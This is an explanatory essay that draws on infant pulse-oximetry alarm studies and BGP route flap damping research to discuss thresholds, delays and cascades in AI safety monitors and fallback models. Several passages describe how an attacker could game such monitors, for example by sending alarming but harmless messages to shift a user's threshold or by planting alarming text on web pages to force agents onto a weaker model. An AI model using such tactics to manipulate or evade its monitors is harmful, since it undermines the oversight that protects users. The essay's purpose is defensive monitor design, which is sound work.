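More smoothing didn't clearly reduce alarms in a small study of home monitors. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* estimated how often alarms would sound for 20 babies with a chronic lung disease. At a typical setting, with a 90% oxygen saturation limit and no delay, the median was 23 alarms in eight hours. Averaging the readings over 16 seconds instead of 8 made no significant difference at that setting, though a study this small could have missed a modest effect. With an 80%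 limit and a 15-second delay, the median fell below one.

A few patients cause most of the alarms. In Lansdowne and colleagues' data, 10% of the records accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate at the original settings and 82% at the loosest. They suggest adjusting the settings for each patient and changing them during the stay, since 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms even at the original settings. A nurse can safely lower the limit for someone whose oxygen is always low. Raising the threshold for a chatbot user whose scores are always high would help a toxicologist, but an attacker could get the same change by sending alarming but harmless messages for a week. Adjustments for AI users therefore need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified employer.

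The right threshold can also depend on whether an intervention is already running. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of newborns in Kenya, most readings outside the limits were above the upper limit of 95%. Such a reading is reassuring in a baby breathing ordinary air, but in a premature baby receiving extra oxygen it can mean too much oxygen, which raises the risk of eye damage. The study recommends keeping the upper limit for babies on oxygen and removing it for the rest. Thresholds on a model's internal scores should likewise take into account whether the model is already being steered.

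### How route flap damping works

The internet's tens of thousands of networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If a link keeps failing and recovering, its network repeatedly withdraws and re-announces the route, which engineers call flapping. In the early 1990s, each flap made routers across the internet recalculate their routes, and the load sometimes crashed them.

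*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a remedy for routes that change repeatedly. A router keeps a penalty for each route it hears from a neighbour and increases it each time the route changes. If the penalty passes an upper level, the router suppresses the route, or stops using it. Between changes the penalty decays exponentially, and when it falls below a lower level, the router uses the route again. The design combines smoothing, a gap between the two levels and a maximum suppression time.

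Two major manufacturers, Cisco and Juniper, both chose a half-life of 15 minutes, a reuse level of 750 and a maximum of 60 minutes. A withdrawal adds 1,000 and a change of path adds 500. Cisco's routers suppress a route at 2,000 and Juniper's at 3,000. The time until reuse is

minutes until reuse = 15 × log₂(penalty / 750)

If the route doesn't change again, a penalty of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. Further changes lengthen the suppression, much as new flags extend OpenAI's account-level checks.

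Villamizar and colleagues also recommended that a route's penalty decay more slowly while the route is down, because time without a working link is weak evidence that the route has become stable. Similarly, time that a conversation spends on a fallback model is weak evidence that the original model would now behave normally. They also suggested suppressing a route sooner if a good alternative exists. By the same logic, a provider with a strong fallback model can use a lower entry threshold.

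### How one change could cut off a healthy route for an hour

Routers based the penalty on the number of messages they received about a link, although it was meant to measure how unstable the link was. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that one failure could produce enough messages to trigger suppression.

In their example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to each other. A website sits behind network 1, and another network, X, can reach it only through network 5. Network 1 loses the website and withdraws its route. Network 5 still remembers what its other neighbours told it, so it tries a series of routes that no longer work, and it reports each one to X:

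| Message from network 5 to X | Penalty added | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| New path through network 2 | 500 | 500 |
| New path through networks 2 and 3 | 500 | 1,000 |
| New path through networks 3, 4 and 2 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Route withdrawn | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The total penalty is slightly below 2,500 because of decay, but still well above Cisco's limit of 2,000, so X ignores the announcement when the website comes back. On Juniper's settings, the announcement adds another 1,000 and takes the penalty past the limit of 3,000. The website has failed once and recovered, yet X can't reach it for at least 15 minutes, and the formula gives 26 minutes for a penalty of 2,500.

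Most of that wait comes from the gap. If the router reused the route as soon as the penalty fell below 2,000, the wait would be about 5 minutes instead of 26. The gap is useful when a link is unstable, but here the penalty is high only because of messages from the recovery process, and the gap makes the mistaken suppression last five times as long.

In simulations of larger groups of fully connected networks, X could wait up to an hour, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping. Shortening the interval between router updates from 30 seconds to 5 made the suppression longer, because the routers merged fewer short-lived changes into one message. Mao and colleagues also searched one day of real messages from each of two public archives and found 8,533 and 6,828 sequences that could have triggered suppression in this way, but they couldn't tell how many did.

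### When ending one suppression starts another

Exploring dead routes explains the first suppression, but *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping*, by Zhang, Pei and colleagues, attributes only about 30% of the delay after a single flap to that exploration. Most of the rest comes from routers ending their suppressions at different times.

They simulated 100 routers and one link that failed and recovered a minute later:

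1. Within two minutes, the flap had produced several hundred messages, and routers had suppressed the route on about 275 connections. The router next to the faulty link was not among them, because it had seen only one failure.
2. For the next 24 minutes, no router sent any messages.
3. The first suppressions then ended. Those routers announced that the route was available again, and their neighbours counted each announcement as another change and raised their own penalties.
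4. Some neighbours suppressed the route for longer, and others suppressed it again. The last message came 86 minutes after the flap.

One router seven steps away would have started using the route again after about 33 minutes, but the announcements pushed its penalty back above the limit and then raised it three more times. The router didn't use the route again until more than 83 minutes had passed, although the link had been working for almost all of that time.

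This is the best-documented case of runaway triggering in a system with two thresholds. The end of one intervention produced the signal that started or prolonged the next, though the network eventually settled. The results come from simulations in which every router used damping with the same settings. When Zhang and colleagues added the commercial rules that limit which routes networks share, far fewer routers were affected, but the affected routers still waited much longer than intended.

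Five flaps in a row caused no such cascade, because by then the router next to the faulty link had suppressed the route itself. Its suppression outlasted that of every other router, so theirs ended without any announcement. Damping worked as designed against persistent trouble but failed on small disturbances, which are much more common among well-behaved routes. A team that tests an intervention only on sustained attacks could miss the equivalent failure.

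Zhang and colleagues propose labeling every message with the event that caused it, using the link's name and a sequence number. A router adds to the penalty only the first time it sees each label. In their simulations, this removed both the false suppressions and the cascade. Mao and colleagues had proposed a simpler filter that ignores a run of steadily worse or steadily better routes, but it doesn't stop the announcements that follow a reuse from raising penalties.

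The same remedy could work for a group of AI agents. Suppose one agent reads a flagged web page and sends a quotation from it to three others, which send summaries back. A monitor that adds up flags would count the page several times, and a notice that an intervention had ended might add another flag if it described the original danger. Labelling the page once, and keeping the label on any text copied from it, would prevent this. Such labelling is harder than in routing, because a model can paraphrase the page and lose the label. A monitor also shouldn't discard every repetition, since ten attempts by a user to get the same dangerous answer are stronger evidence than one.

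### Why operators turned damping off and how it returned

In 2006, Smith and Panigl's *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* advised internet providers not to use damping, concluding that "the cure has become worse than the disease". RIPE, a forum of network operators centred on Europe, had earlier recommended standard settings for damping. The paper cited measurements in which one withdrawal produced 41 routing events a few networks away. Routers had also become much more powerful, so flapping no longer threatened to crash them.

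Seven years later, RIPE changed its advice again. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping*, reported that 3% of prefixes, which are blocks of internet addresses, caused 36% of routing messages. They recommended keeping damping for the worst offenders by raising the upper level to at least 6,000. An internet standard, RFC 7196, followed a year later. In it, Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, give results from a week of real traffic in 2010. The last column below comes from the decay formula, with the reuse level still at 750:

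| Suppress above | Prefixes suppressed during the week | Reduction in routing messages | Shortest suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% | 21 minutes |
| 4,000 | 3.42% | 26% | 36 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% | 45 minutes |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% | 60 minutes |

Raising the suppression threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 90% of the prefixes that damping would have suppressed and kept about 40% of the reduction in messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommend at least 12,000 for cautious operators. They changed only the upper threshold, so the gap between it and the lower one became much wider. Suppressions are now rare, but each one lasts longer, so a healthy route that is suppressed is worse off than before. A team that raises the entry threshold of a safety monitor to reduce false alarms should check whether its exit threshold needs to move as well.

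The settings can also cancel each other out. With a reuse level of 750 and a 15-minute half-life, a maximum suppression of 60 minutes limits the penalty to 750 × 2⁴, or 12,000. An operator who raised the upper level to 12,000 and changed nothing else could therefore disable damping without noticing. Pelsser and colleagues point out this limit, and they require manufacturers to raise a separate built-in ceiling to at least 50,000. They also propose a test mode, similar to shadow mode for a safety monitor, in which the router calculates penalties but suppresses nothing.

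Attackers can also exploit damping. Pelsser and colleagues note that someone can fake flaps to make routers suppress a victim's addresses. An attacker could similarly plant alarming text on a web page so that any agent that reads it falls back to a weaker model. A higher threshold makes both attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

The routing penalty counts changes, so a route that stays down adds nothing to it. A safety monitor, however, has to catch a conversation that stays dangerous. Adding a penalty each time a probe's score crosses its threshold would therefore be a way to control flicker, not to detect danger. Wrongly suppressing a route can also make a website unreachable, while a user wrongly switched to a weaker model still gets an answer.

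RFC 7196 recommended that manufacturers leave their default settings unchanged to avoid disrupting existing networks. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) found that at least 9% of the networks it measured still used damping, most of them with the old defaults. A bad threshold that comes with freely available steering software could stay in use for as long as those defaults have, whereas an AI company that runs its own monitor can correct one for all its users at once.
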